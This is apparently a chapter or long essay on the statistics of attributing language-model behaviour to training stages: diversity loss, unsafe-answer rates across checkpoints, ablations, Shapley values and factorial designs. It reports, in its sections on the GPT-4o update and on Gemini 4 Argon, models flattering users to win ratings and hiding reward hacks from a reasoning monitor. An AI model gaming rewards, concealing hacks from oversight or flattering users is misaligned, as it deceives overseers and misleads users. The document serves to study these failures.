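Most of the loss of variety and most of the gain in quality came in the same step, the SFT that turned the base model into Think's first checkpoint. The estimated effective number of distinct stories among the 16, another measure of variety, fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for both final models. The change would look like a creative decline if only the diversity scores were reported, and like an improvement if only the judge's choices were.

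The base model is easy to beat, however. It has had little training in answering requests, so some of its variety may come from stories that ignore the prompt or wander off. It also scored only 0.23 on a measure of varied wording, against 0.80 for Think, which could mean that it often repeated itself. The judge preferred the post-trained stories over 97% of the time, which shows that post-training improved on the base model's stories but not that the results are good. Karouzos and colleagues treat these judgments as supplementary because AI judges are unreliable on creative work.

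How narrow the later stories are also depends on the measure. The diversity score uses embeddings of whole answers, and Qiu and colleagues found that these reflect a shared theme more readily than shared content. On a measure of whether stories make compatible or contradictory statements, Think's stories differed from one another almost as much as the base model's (1.12 against 1.16), while Instruct's scored lower, at 1.02.

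Think and Instruct ended with almost the same story diversity, 0.199 and 0.202, even though only Think reasons before it writes. Both branches went through Think's SFT, so comparing them cannot show how diverse their stories would have been without that reasoning training.

Differences in answer length could also explain the changes between checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues compared tasks and found that those with longer answers did not systematically have more or less diversity. That comparison averages over all 13 models and would miss a training stage that made the stories more uniform by making them longer or shorter.

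### Removing wrong answers or narrowing the right ones?

A model that gives 16 answers to a mathematics problem may give varied answers because it makes varied mistakes. Training that removes the mistakes will reduce diversity, and few people would object. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all answers and once over correct answers only. Let $D^{\text{all}}$ and $D^{\text{right}}$ be these two scores. The share of the loss that persists among correct answers is

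$$\text{share} = \frac{D^{\text{right}}_{\text{base}} - D^{\text{right}}_{\text{final}}}{D^{\text{all}}_{\text{base}} - D^{\text{all}}_{\text{final}}}$$

A share near 0 means that training mostly removed wrong answers, while a share near 1 means that similarity among the correct answers rose almost as much as it did across the full set.

Karouzos and colleagues report that 83% of the loss on IFEval persisted among correct answers, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on the programming test MBPP, and under 10% on HumanEval. Applying the formula to the average scores in their appendix gives higher shares for several tasks, including about 65% for Think on MBPP, but IFEval still has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest.

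The correct-only score also covers partly different sets of problems before and after training. It requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, and the base model reaches that number on fewer prompts than the trained models do.

Narrowing among correct answers can reduce the benefit of asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it raised Think's by only 0.4 points because Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same. Most of those answers were right, so Think was still much more accurate overall.

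Stories have no correct answers to check against, so nobody can calculate this share for them. The share ranges from under 10% to over 80% on the checkable tasks, so those tasks give little basis for a guess. The fall from 0.540 to about 0.200 may be mostly a loss of bad stories or mostly a loss of good ones. Human raters could help by removing the poor stories from both sets and then comparing the variety that remains.

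### Unsafe answers at each stage

The same family of checkpoints can show when a model learns to refuse harmful requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of the 7-billion-weight checkpoints on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, two public safety tests. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave real help with the request.

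| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT coincided with by far the largest improvement. DPO, which people often think of as an alignment method, made the models less safe in both branches and on both tests. Comparing only the base and final models would not have revealed this setback.

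Some of these changes are small in absolute terms. On SORRY-Bench, Instruct gave about 13 unsafe answers after SFT, 23 after DPO and 17 at the end, so a few borderline judgments could change the pattern. The rise on AILuminate, from about 58 to 107, is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts. SORRY-Bench's own judge model also labeled more answers as compliant with harmful requests after DPO in both branches, although it was much stricter overall. It labeled 34.6% of the final Think model's answers compliant, while Claude Haiku judged 7.6% unsafe.

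The SFT step is still a bundle of more than two million examples of many kinds, so comparing the checkpoints before and after it cannot show which examples taught the model to refuse. Isolating the effect of the safety examples would require repeating SFT without them. Latif and colleagues also changed the test format at this step, giving the base model plain text to continue and later checkpoints the requests in a chat format.

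At every stage, Think gave more unsafe answers than Instruct. The gap between the final models was 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Latif and colleagues warn that the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the branches also differ in their data and objectives.

The safety gap between Instruct and Think may come from Instruct's extra round of SFT rather than from reasoning training. The paper describes the two branches as starting from the same base model, but this is true only indirectly, because Instruct had a second round of SFT on top of Think's. During that round, its unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.9% to 3.0%. The test settings also differed, since Instruct models could write at most 1,024 tokens and Think models 12,000.

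The RL-Zero models allow the cleanest comparison in the family because they share a base model and a training method and skip the other stages. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the version trained on instruction following to 55.7% for the one trained on general requests. The mathematics version scored 35.1%, close to the base model's 39.0%. The rewards and prompts used in reinforcement learning evidently mattered a great deal. Only one of the five models was less safe than the base model on this benchmark, so the results don't support a general claim that reinforcement learning makes models less safe.

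### Turning reasoning on and off

Some models let users switch written reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in data and training history cannot explain a difference between them. However, comparing the modes measures only part of the effect of reasoning.

Let $w_0$ be a model's weights before reasoning training and $w_1$ its weights afterwards, and let $Y(w, m)$ be the score with weights $w$ in mode $m$. A company that trains its model to reason and then turns reasoning on changes the score by

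$$Y(w_1, \text{on}) - Y(w_0, \text{off}) = [Y(w_1, \text{on}) - Y(w_1, \text{off})] + [Y(w_1, \text{off}) - Y(w_0, \text{off})]$$

The switch measures the first bracket, the effect of reasoning at answer time. The second bracket is the change that training made to the model's direct answers, and measuring it requires the weights from before reasoning training. If that training made a model more willing to help with harmful requests in both modes, flipping the switch would reveal nothing. (Mediation analysis, which comes later, treats such direct and indirect effects formally.)

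Latif and colleagues used the switch in four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with the same safety tests as before:

| Model size (weights) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning raised the unsafe rate at every model size. Among requests that a model answered both with and without reasoning, the increases ranged from 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The increases for the three smaller models are unlikely to be due to chance, but the result for the largest was borderline ($p = 0.0535$).

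The increases were bigger, from 5.2 to 13.4 points, when unsafe reasoning also counted as a violation. This measure is biased toward finding more violations with reasoning on, since a model with reasoning off writes no reasoning that could be unsafe. It is still useful to anyone whose product shows the reasoning to users.

These results support the claim that turning reasoning on when using these weights makes unsafe answers somewhat more common. Latif and colleagues go further by listing an evaluation of the "broad loss of safety resulting from reasoning post-training" among their contributions, although they correctly state in their appendix that the switch does not measure the effect of a training stage. Moreover, in the Olmo 3 results, unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 8.9% after the SFT that taught the base model to reason at length.

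Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning was making Think's answers so alike. Think has no official way to turn reasoning off, so they started its reply with an empty reasoning block so that it would answer directly. On 12 of the 15 tasks, diversity rose only slightly, stayed about the same or fell. For stories it rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540. By the equation above, with the base model as $w_0$, reasoning at answer time accounts for 0.046 of the total fall of 0.341. The remaining 0.295 persists when Think answers directly and reflects everything that happened between the base model and the final one.

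This small effect is in the same direction as the one in Parikh's one-word census, where most models with a reasoning switch gave less conventional answers with reasoning off. Both results suggest that reasoning at answer time can make creative responses a little more predictable, though in Think the larger change was already in the weights.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that suppressing reasoning never restores diversity. Their own results for the three summarization tasks contradict this:

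| Task | Diversity: base model | Think, reasoning on | Think, reasoning off | Preferred to the reference summary: reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (online posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

On TL;DR, turning reasoning off restored more than four-fifths of the lost diversity. The summaries also became much worse, so much of the restored diversity may be variation among bad summaries. It is hard to tell whether any of it is useful without separating good summaries from bad ones, as the researchers did with answers in mathematics.

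The intervention is also unlike anything in Think's training. Its SFT examples all contained reasoning, so the model had no practice with an empty block. Accuracy fell sharply on some tasks, with first-try success on HumanEval dropping from 88% to 56%. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the test takes the model outside its training conditions, yet they also use it to argue that differences in format cannot explain the gap between Think and Instruct. The model may be repeating itself in this test because it is impaired, so showing that format is not the cause would take a version of Think trained to answer directly.

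### When the intermediate scores are missing

Saved checkpoints help only if someone runs the same tests on all of them. Amazon's Rufus-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, went through eight consecutive training stages, starting from the base version of another company's model, GLM-4.5-Air. According to *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the sequence began with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages for using tools, and finally reinforcement learning against a reward model that scores the general quality of answers. The paper's results table has a row for each stage, but most of its cells are empty because the tests at each stage covered mainly the skills that stage was meant to improve.

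For creative writing, the table has scores from only two of the eight stages. On a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 compares a model's writing with an older GPT-4's, Rufus-Air won 38.6% of comparisons before the final stage and 53.0% after it. The official GLM-4.5-Air release, built from the same base model, won 60.3%. The published scores are consistent with the seven earlier stages lowering Rufus-Air's score one after another, with a single stage causing most of the drop, or with the model never having written well to begin with.

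The final step is easier to interpret because the scores come from just before and just after one stage. That stage was meant to make answers concise, helpful and harmless, and the creative writing score rose by 14.4 points. Training that includes harmlessness therefore does not always make creative writing worse, at least when measured by quality. The effect of harmlessness alone is unknown, because a single reward model scored every aspect of an answer and a separate penalty discouraged long ones. The comparison also doesn't measure output diversity.

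In the same table, the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, fell from 67.8% after the coding-tools stage to 65.6% for the finished model. The drop could be an alignment tax from the final stage, which included a reward for harmless answers, or it could come from the web-search training before it. Nobody reports a score from between those two stages, so their effects can't be separated. Chang and colleagues decline to attribute such changes to any one stage because they did not track a single set of benchmarks throughout.

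They apply the same caution to Seal-0, a test of difficult web searches on which the score fell from 54.0% to 51.4%. Only the final stage lies between these two measurements, so the problem might be measurement noise rather than the empty cells. The finished model scored 88.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems in one evaluation and 90.0% in another.

The SFT row has a different weakness. Chang and colleagues compare their SFT checkpoint with the official GLM-4.5-Air release, which has its own complete post-training, instead of with the base model that SFT started from. The table's 6.6-point gain in competition mathematics is therefore the difference between two post-trained models and doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

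Even with every cell filled, the table would show each stage's effect only in the order that Amazon chose. Chang and colleagues report that training on instruction following helped more after reasoning training than directly after SFT. Small gains would also remain uncertain. The checkpoint from after the instruction-following stage has published scores of 71.1% and 73.36% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Those scores come from identical weights but differ by 2.3 points, which is more than either of the gains the table shows for the coding-tools stage (1.4 and 2.2 points).

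## Does testing one change at a time reveal its effect?

Testing a training recipe that the developer never tried requires training a new model. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on the pretraining data of the first OLMo models, describes how to do this for changes to data. The researchers trained one model on a baseline dataset and another on a dataset with a single alteration, keeping the architecture and training procedure the same. Full-size repeats would have cost too much, so they used models with 1.2 billion weights and stopped after 150 billion tokens. Applying the results to a large, fully trained model requires assuming that the alteration would have a similar effect there.

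Even a perfectly run ablation measures a change's effect within only one recipe.

### Adding a change or taking it away

An experimenter can test a single change by adding it to the old recipe or removing it from the new one. Suppose the invented company from earlier trains both of its missing models. The model with only reasoning training scores 54 for creative writing (instead of the 50 assumed in the checkpoint example), and the model with only safety fine-tuning scores 58.

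| | Without safety fine-tuning | With safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning training** | 60 (old release) | 58 |
| **With reasoning training** | 54 | 45 (new release) |

Each kind of ablation uses a different pair of cells:

| | Reasoning training | Safety fine-tuning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding it to the old recipe | 54 − 60 = −6 | 58 − 60 = −2 | −8 |
| Removing it from the new recipe | 45 − 58 = −13 | 45 − 54 = −9 | −22 |

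The true difference between the releases is −15, so neither sum is right. The gap comes from the interaction:

$$Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} = 45 - 54 - 58 + 60 = -7$$

Together, the two changes cause a drop 7 points larger than the sum of their separate drops. The adding experiments never put both changes in one model, so they don't measure this extra drop. In the removal experiments, taking out either change also eliminates the extra drop, so summing the two results counts it twice.

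A company that tested each change by adding it alone would expect the combined model to score 52, but it would score 45. A company that tested each change by removing it alone might expect a score of 67 after dropping both, but the score would only return to 60.

Removing or adding one change at a time can miss an effect entirely. If either of two changes is enough to make a model refuse a request, removing just one leaves the refusal in place, so each change appears to do nothing. Each change also appears to do nothing when the refusal requires both and only one is added.

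### Sharing out the interaction

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings among its members, gives each training change a contribution such that the contributions add up to the total difference in score between the releases. Calculating it involves adding the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the score moves with each addition. A change's Shapley value is the average movement in score when that change is added, taken over all the orders.

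| Order | Reasoning training | Safety fine-tuning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training first | −6 | −9 | −15 |
| Safety fine-tuning first | −13 | −2 | −15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −9.5 | −5.5 | −15 |

The sums are correct because every order starts at 60 and ends at 45. In general, let $N$ be the set of $k$ changes and $Y(S)$ the score of a recipe that includes only the changes in $S$. The Shapley value of change $i$ is

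$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[Y(S \cup \{i\}) - Y(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which the changes in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. These orders are used only for averaging, and the formula assumes that the finished model doesn't depend on the order in which the company ran the training stages.

The Shapley value splits the interaction of −7 equally, adding −3.5 to each change's effect on the old recipe. This equal split is a convention that the four scores don't require. A safety team could argue that its training was nearly harmless until reasoning training was added, and attribute the whole interaction to reasoning training. The reasoning team could instead attribute the whole interaction to safety training. In both accounts, the effects would add up to −15.

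The Shapley value is also a poor guide to decisions. Dropping safety fine-tuning from the new recipe would gain 9 points, and leaving it out of the old one would gain 2. The Shapley value averages these to 5.5, which is not the gain from either choice. Calculating it also takes a lot of compute, since it requires the score of every possible recipe.

### Changes that looked good alone

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that testing changes separately can fail to reveal a problem with their combination. For a major update to the model, OpenAI often tests many small post-training adjustments independently, combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. The independent tests are in effect ablations that add one change at a time.

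OpenAI put the combined model through automated tests, safety evaluations and hands-on trials by staff. It also ran *A/B tests*, which give a small number of users the new model and compare their reactions with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it.

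The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company clearly saw the problem, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. The fuller account of May 2 put more emphasis on the combination of changes. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, even though each had looked beneficial. OpenAI had also seen the memory feature worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

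Changes that are harmless individually could be harmful together. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering answer 3 points below a candid one, and each of three changes moves the balance 1.2 points toward flattery. The candid answer still scores higher after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher after all three.

| Changes included | Flattering answer's advantage | Answer that training reinforces |
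|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | Candid |
| Any one | −1.8 | Candid |
| Any two | −0.6 | Candid |
| All three | +0.6 | Flattering |

Adding any one of the three changes to the old recipe leaves the model candid, so each change would seem to have no effect on candor. Removing any one from the full bundle makes it candid again, so each could look like the whole cause.

A simpler explanation also fits OpenAI's account. One of the changes may have made the model sycophantic on its own but still "looked beneficial" because the separate tests didn't measure sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch evaluation that tracked it. Sycophancy scores for the separately tested versions could distinguish the two explanations.

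The A/B tests had a related weakness. Their outcomes included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on those same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people could do well on the tests because of its flattery, which was the fault OpenAI needed to find.

In the invented company's table, a rollback means returning from the new release's 45 to the old release's 60. If the flattery stops, something in the bundle caused the flattery, because the users and most of the product stayed the same. But a rollback reverses every change at once, so it gives the same difference with the sign flipped and cannot show whether the ratings signal was enough by itself or whether the fresher data played any part. OpenAI's rollback did not even give a clean before-and-after comparison for the whole bundle, because OpenAI had edited the system prompt the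 night before. To find the responsible part, the invented company would have to retrain the model without the ratings signal, keep everything else the same and measure sycophancy again.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google reported a training accident in October 2026 for which it did have a comparison run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been affecting what a model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts were *reward hacks*, ways to earn a high grade without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

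The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analyzed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of that run:

| Measure | Change from start to end |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
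| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop is much larger than that fall, perhaps because the model still mentioned most hacks but used fewer telltale words.

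All three figures compare the start of a run with its end, and many things change during training. The model may discover new hacks, or get so used to an old one that it no longer needs to write out the steps. The comparison run helps to rule out such explanations. Google calls it a "comparable run" from after Google had removed the visibility of the model's thoughts, which presumably means that the grader could no longer see them. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning, and not training in general, caused the 61% drop in the other.

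This is stronger evidence than a rollback because the comparison targets one suspected cause. How well it isolates that cause depends on what "comparable" means. If two runs start from the same checkpoint, use the same tasks and last equally long, they differ only in what the grader can see. But the second run came after the fix, so the comparison would also include any other fixes made in the meantime. The two runs may also differ by chance.

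The evidence that the penalty had an effect is also better for the silent share than for the 26% rise in signs of hacking. If the penalty made the model mention hacks less often without making it hack less, some rise in the silent share follows almost automatically. Attributing the 26% rise to the penalty requires a separate comparison, since models may learn to hack more during such training whether or not anyone penalizes their reasoning.

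### Removing everything after SFT

Researchers can also remove whole stages of training. In an informal research update, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them Gemini's usual SFT but none of the later training, and compared them with the production models. The tests covered moral dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. Automated raters also looked for problem behaviors in answers to 50,000 anonymized user prompts.

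The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly, which the team had not expected. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most safety-relevant properties in Gemini, but they warn against extending the result to other model families.

The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the later stages make little net difference on these tests to a model that has already had this SFT. Reinforcement learning might still teach the same behavior to a model that had skipped SFT, and if so, removing either stage alone would change the behavior little. Olmo 3 gives some reason to suspect this, since its RL-Zero model for instruction following had no SFT but was much safer than the base model in Latif and colleagues' tests. Testing this in Gemini would require a version trained with the later stages but without SFT.

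### Taking out the safety data

The most direct ablation for testing claims about an alignment tax removes the safety data and keeps everything else. The Allen Institute for AI did this for Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe that it applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The institute trained the 8-billion-weight version on the full SFT mix and again without the safety datasets (Lambert et al., *Tulu 3*, 2024).

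| Test | Full SFT mix | Without safety data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of several tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 | −18.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 76.9 | +0.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 32.6 | +1.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.5 | −1.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 | −1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
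| Average of all 12 scores | 60.1 | 58.0 | −2.1 |

The average makes the loss from removing safety data look broader than it was, because safety is one of the 12 scores. The other 11 fell by only about 0.6 points on average. The experiment therefore found no overall alignment tax, in the sense that including safety data did not lower the average of these 11 scores. It may have slightly reduced mathematics performance, since both mathematics scores rose slightly without it, but differences of about a point could be due to chance.

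Lambert and colleagues describe the safety data as generally "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it affects safety and leaves other skills about the same. That description is fair for this mix, but a removal experiment can't show that the same data would leave other skills intact in another recipe. Non-safety data also affected safety, since removing WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the safety score from 93.1 to 95.2.

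The effect of safety data also depends on its contents. Tülu 3's included harmless prompts that resemble requests a model should decline, and Lambert and colleagues found that these contrastive prompts helped prevent needless refusals. A dataset containing only refusals might have had a larger downside.

Ettinger and colleagues ran the opposite experiment while developing Olmo 3. They started with a small mix of 100,000 reasoning examples, added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time, and trained a separate model on each combination. All the models started from an internal OLMo 2 checkpoint.

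| Training data | Average of nine tests | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 35.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Base mix + safety | 40.9 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| Base mix + multilingual examples | 41.9 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| Base mix + chat | 44.2 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| Base mix + precise instructions | 45.9 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 70.4 |

In the first two rows, adding safety data lowered the programming score by 3.7 points and raised the chat score by 14. Most of this change may come from adding almost anything that isn't mathematics or code to a mix built around reasoning problems, because multilingual, chat and instruction data each lowered the programming score even more and raised the chat score by at least 11 points. None of the nine tests measured safety, so they can't show how the safety data affected it.

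The programming results also conflict. Adding safety data lowered the HumanEval score in the Olmo 3 experiment, but removing it lowered the score in the Tülu 3 experiment. The effect of safety data may depend on the rest of the training mix, as it does in the invented example, but the two experiments also used different models, amounts of data and kinds of answers (Olmo 3's contained written-out reasoning).

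### Removing data also shrinks the dataset

Removing safety data also leaves a model with fewer training examples. In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues found that the average score kept rising as they used more of the mix, so some of the small losses in other skills might also have occurred if they had removed the same amount of any other data.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) includes a control for this problem. Its researchers removed examples from a Tülu mix that they had linked to worse safety, and they also trained models on a mix with randomly chosen examples removed. The results for a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion weights show why the control is useful:

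| Training data | Attack score (lower is safer) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 47.7 ± 0.7 | 37.2 ± 7.4 |
| Random examples removed | 52.0 ± 2.1 | 45.2 ± 0.7 |
| Targeted examples removed | 37.0 ± 1.5 | 46.1 ± 1.4 |

The attack score is for GCG, a method that searches for text strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Targeted removal seems to improve IFEval by 8.9 points over the full mix, but by only 0.9 over random removal, so the choice of examples explains little of the gain. The full mix's score also varied widely, and its low average may be partly due to chance. The safety benefit is larger in the stricter comparison, at 15.0 points over random removal versus 10.7 over the full mix.

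Removing one dataset can change several things at once. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small model with each of seven instruction datasets left out in turn. Tülu 3 was one of the two datasets whose removal did the most damage, but it contains chat, mathematics, code and safety examples, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered. The model's last training stage combined safety with *self-identification*, which teaches a model to say correctly what it is. Meta writes that it gave up some benchmark performance to get both. This loss is an alignment tax relative to the checkpoint before that stage, but the report gives neither its size nor results for a version trained on safety alone, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from safety training.

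Occasionally, a developer releases two models that differ in only one respect. Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think from 750 steps to 2,300, with the same data on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while the AlpacaEval chat score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. An outsider who saw only those two scores might wrongly conclude that the developers had added safety training and that it had reduced chat quality.

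## How does a factorial experiment separate combined changes?

In a *factorial experiment*, each change is a *factor* that the experimenter includes in half of the recipes and leaves out of the other half. The invented company has already run a full two-factor design, because it trained a model for every combination. The four recipes, or *cells*, scored 60 with neither change, 58 with safety fine-tuning alone, 54 with reasoning training alone and 45 with both.

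### From four scores to three effects

To get a factor's main effect, subtract the average score of the recipes without it from the average score of the recipes with it:

$$\text{reasoning training: } \frac{54+45}{2}-\frac{60+58}{2}=-9.5$$

$$\text{safety fine-tuning: } \frac{58+45}{2}-\frac{60+54}{2}=-5.5$$

These numbers equal the Shapley values, and they add up to the total drop of 15 points. Main effects don't always add up to the total change. With three factors, the difference between the full bundle and the old recipe is the sum of the three main effects plus the three-way interaction.

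The interaction of −7 is the effect of safety fine-tuning with reasoning training (−9) minus its effect without (−2). Many statisticians report half of that, −3.5. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the halving to Frank Yates, who set out the methods of factorial experiments in agriculture in 1935. Halving gives the interaction the same precision as the main effects. It also makes the separate effects easy to recover, because adding −3.5 to the main effect of −5.5 gives −9 and subtracting it gives −2. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) uses the halved definition too, so comparing published interactions requires knowing which convention each paper follows.

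Most analysts get these effects from a regression. They code each switch as $x = +1$ when it is on and $x = -1$ when it is off:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_r x_r + \beta_s x_s + \beta_{rs}\, x_r x_s + \varepsilon$$

For the invented company, the fitted equation is

$$y = 54.25 - 4.75\,x_r - 2.75\,x_s - 1.75\,x_r x_s$$

Each coefficient is half of the corresponding effect, as Pashley and Bind point out, because going from off to on moves $x$ by two units. If the analyst codes the switches as 0 and 1 instead, the same four scores give

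$$y = 60 - 6r - 2s - 7rs$$

Both equations reproduce every score, but the coefficient for safety fine-tuning is half its main effect in one equation and its effect on the old recipe in the other. Readers need to know the coding to tell which of these a reported "safety coefficient" is.

### Every run counts in every comparison

Suppose the company adds preference optimization as a third factor and can afford 24 training runs. Suppose also that repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points. A full design puts three runs in each of the eight cells. Every main effect then compares 12 runs with 12 others, so its standard error is

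$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 0.82$$

If the company tested one change at a time, it would divide the 24 runs among four recipes, the old one and three with a single change added. Each effect would compare six runs with six, for a standard error of

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6}} \approx 1.15$$

Matching the factorial design's precision would take 48 runs. Giving the old recipe nine runs and each of the other recipes five lowers the error only slightly, to 1.12.

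However, the smaller error is for the effect averaged over recipes. To estimate the effect of safety fine-tuning in one specific recipe, a company has only three runs with it and three without, which gives a standard error of 1.63. The factorial design is worse for this than testing one change at a time, unless the company assumes the effect is the same in every recipe.

### The dispute over interactions

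In 1935, Jerzy Neyman objected to Yates's methods. He argued that experimenters want to know what a treatment does under particular conditions, and that factorial experiments of ordinary size measure such effects poorly. He thought two-factor interactions were practically undetectable, so an experimenter could miss one and recommend a treatment based on a misleading average. Yates replied that nobody had claimed the average was the same as the separate effects, and that only a factorial experiment could reveal an interaction. He later criticized people who test single factors while guessing at the best setting of the others.

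Medical researchers took up the design for a different reason. In 1978 Richard Peto promoted it as a way to get "two independent answers for the price of one" when two treatments are largely unrelated. ISIS-2, a heart attack trial, assigned 17,187 patients to the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither, and used all the patients' results to estimate each drug's effect. This works if the drugs don't interact, and their effects on deaths did appear to be additive. In later guidance for trials, this condition became a rule that researchers should use factorial designs only when they expect no interaction.

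Walwyn and colleagues argue that this rule fits trials like ISIS-2, where researchers use the average to estimate the effect of one drug alone, but not trials of components that people will receive together, where researchers also need to know the interaction. They illustrate this with a simplified version of a trial of text messages for smokers. Some messages were meant to make smokers more capable of quitting, and others to give them more opportunity to quit.

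| | No opportunity messages | Opportunity messages |
|---|---|---|
| **No capability messages** | 41% not smoking | 43% |
| **Capability messages** | 43% | 31% |

The combination did worst, although testing each kind of message alone would have suggested a small benefit from each and a quit rate of about 45% for the two together. The interaction was statistically significant, but neither main effect was (each was about −5 points), so someone who looked only at the averages would have missed the main finding.

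Developers of language models are in the same position as the researchers in this trial. Their changes end up in a single model, so they have good reason to plan for interactions, but Neyman's worry about precision still applies. With 24 runs, the standard error of a difference of differences is 1.63, twice that of a main effect. Detecting a difference of differences of −2 would therefore take four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of −2. Reporting the interaction as half the difference of differences doesn't make it easier to detect, because the standard error is halved too.

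According to the trial literature, researchers bias the estimated treatment effects if they test for an interaction and drop it from the analysis when the test finds nothing. This happens even when there is no interaction. Walwyn and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which effect the experiment should estimate, then choosing the number of participants and the analysis to suit.

### The training run as the unit of replication

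The standard deviation of 2 points in these calculations describes how much the score varies when someone repeats the whole training run. Testing a model on more prompts doesn't reduce this variation. If an experimenter trains a recipe $n$ times and gives each model its own set of $m$ test items, the variance of the recipe's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{nm}$$

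A larger $m$ shrinks only the second term. We can learn a lot about one model from ten thousand of its stories, but little about what the same recipe would have produced with another seed.

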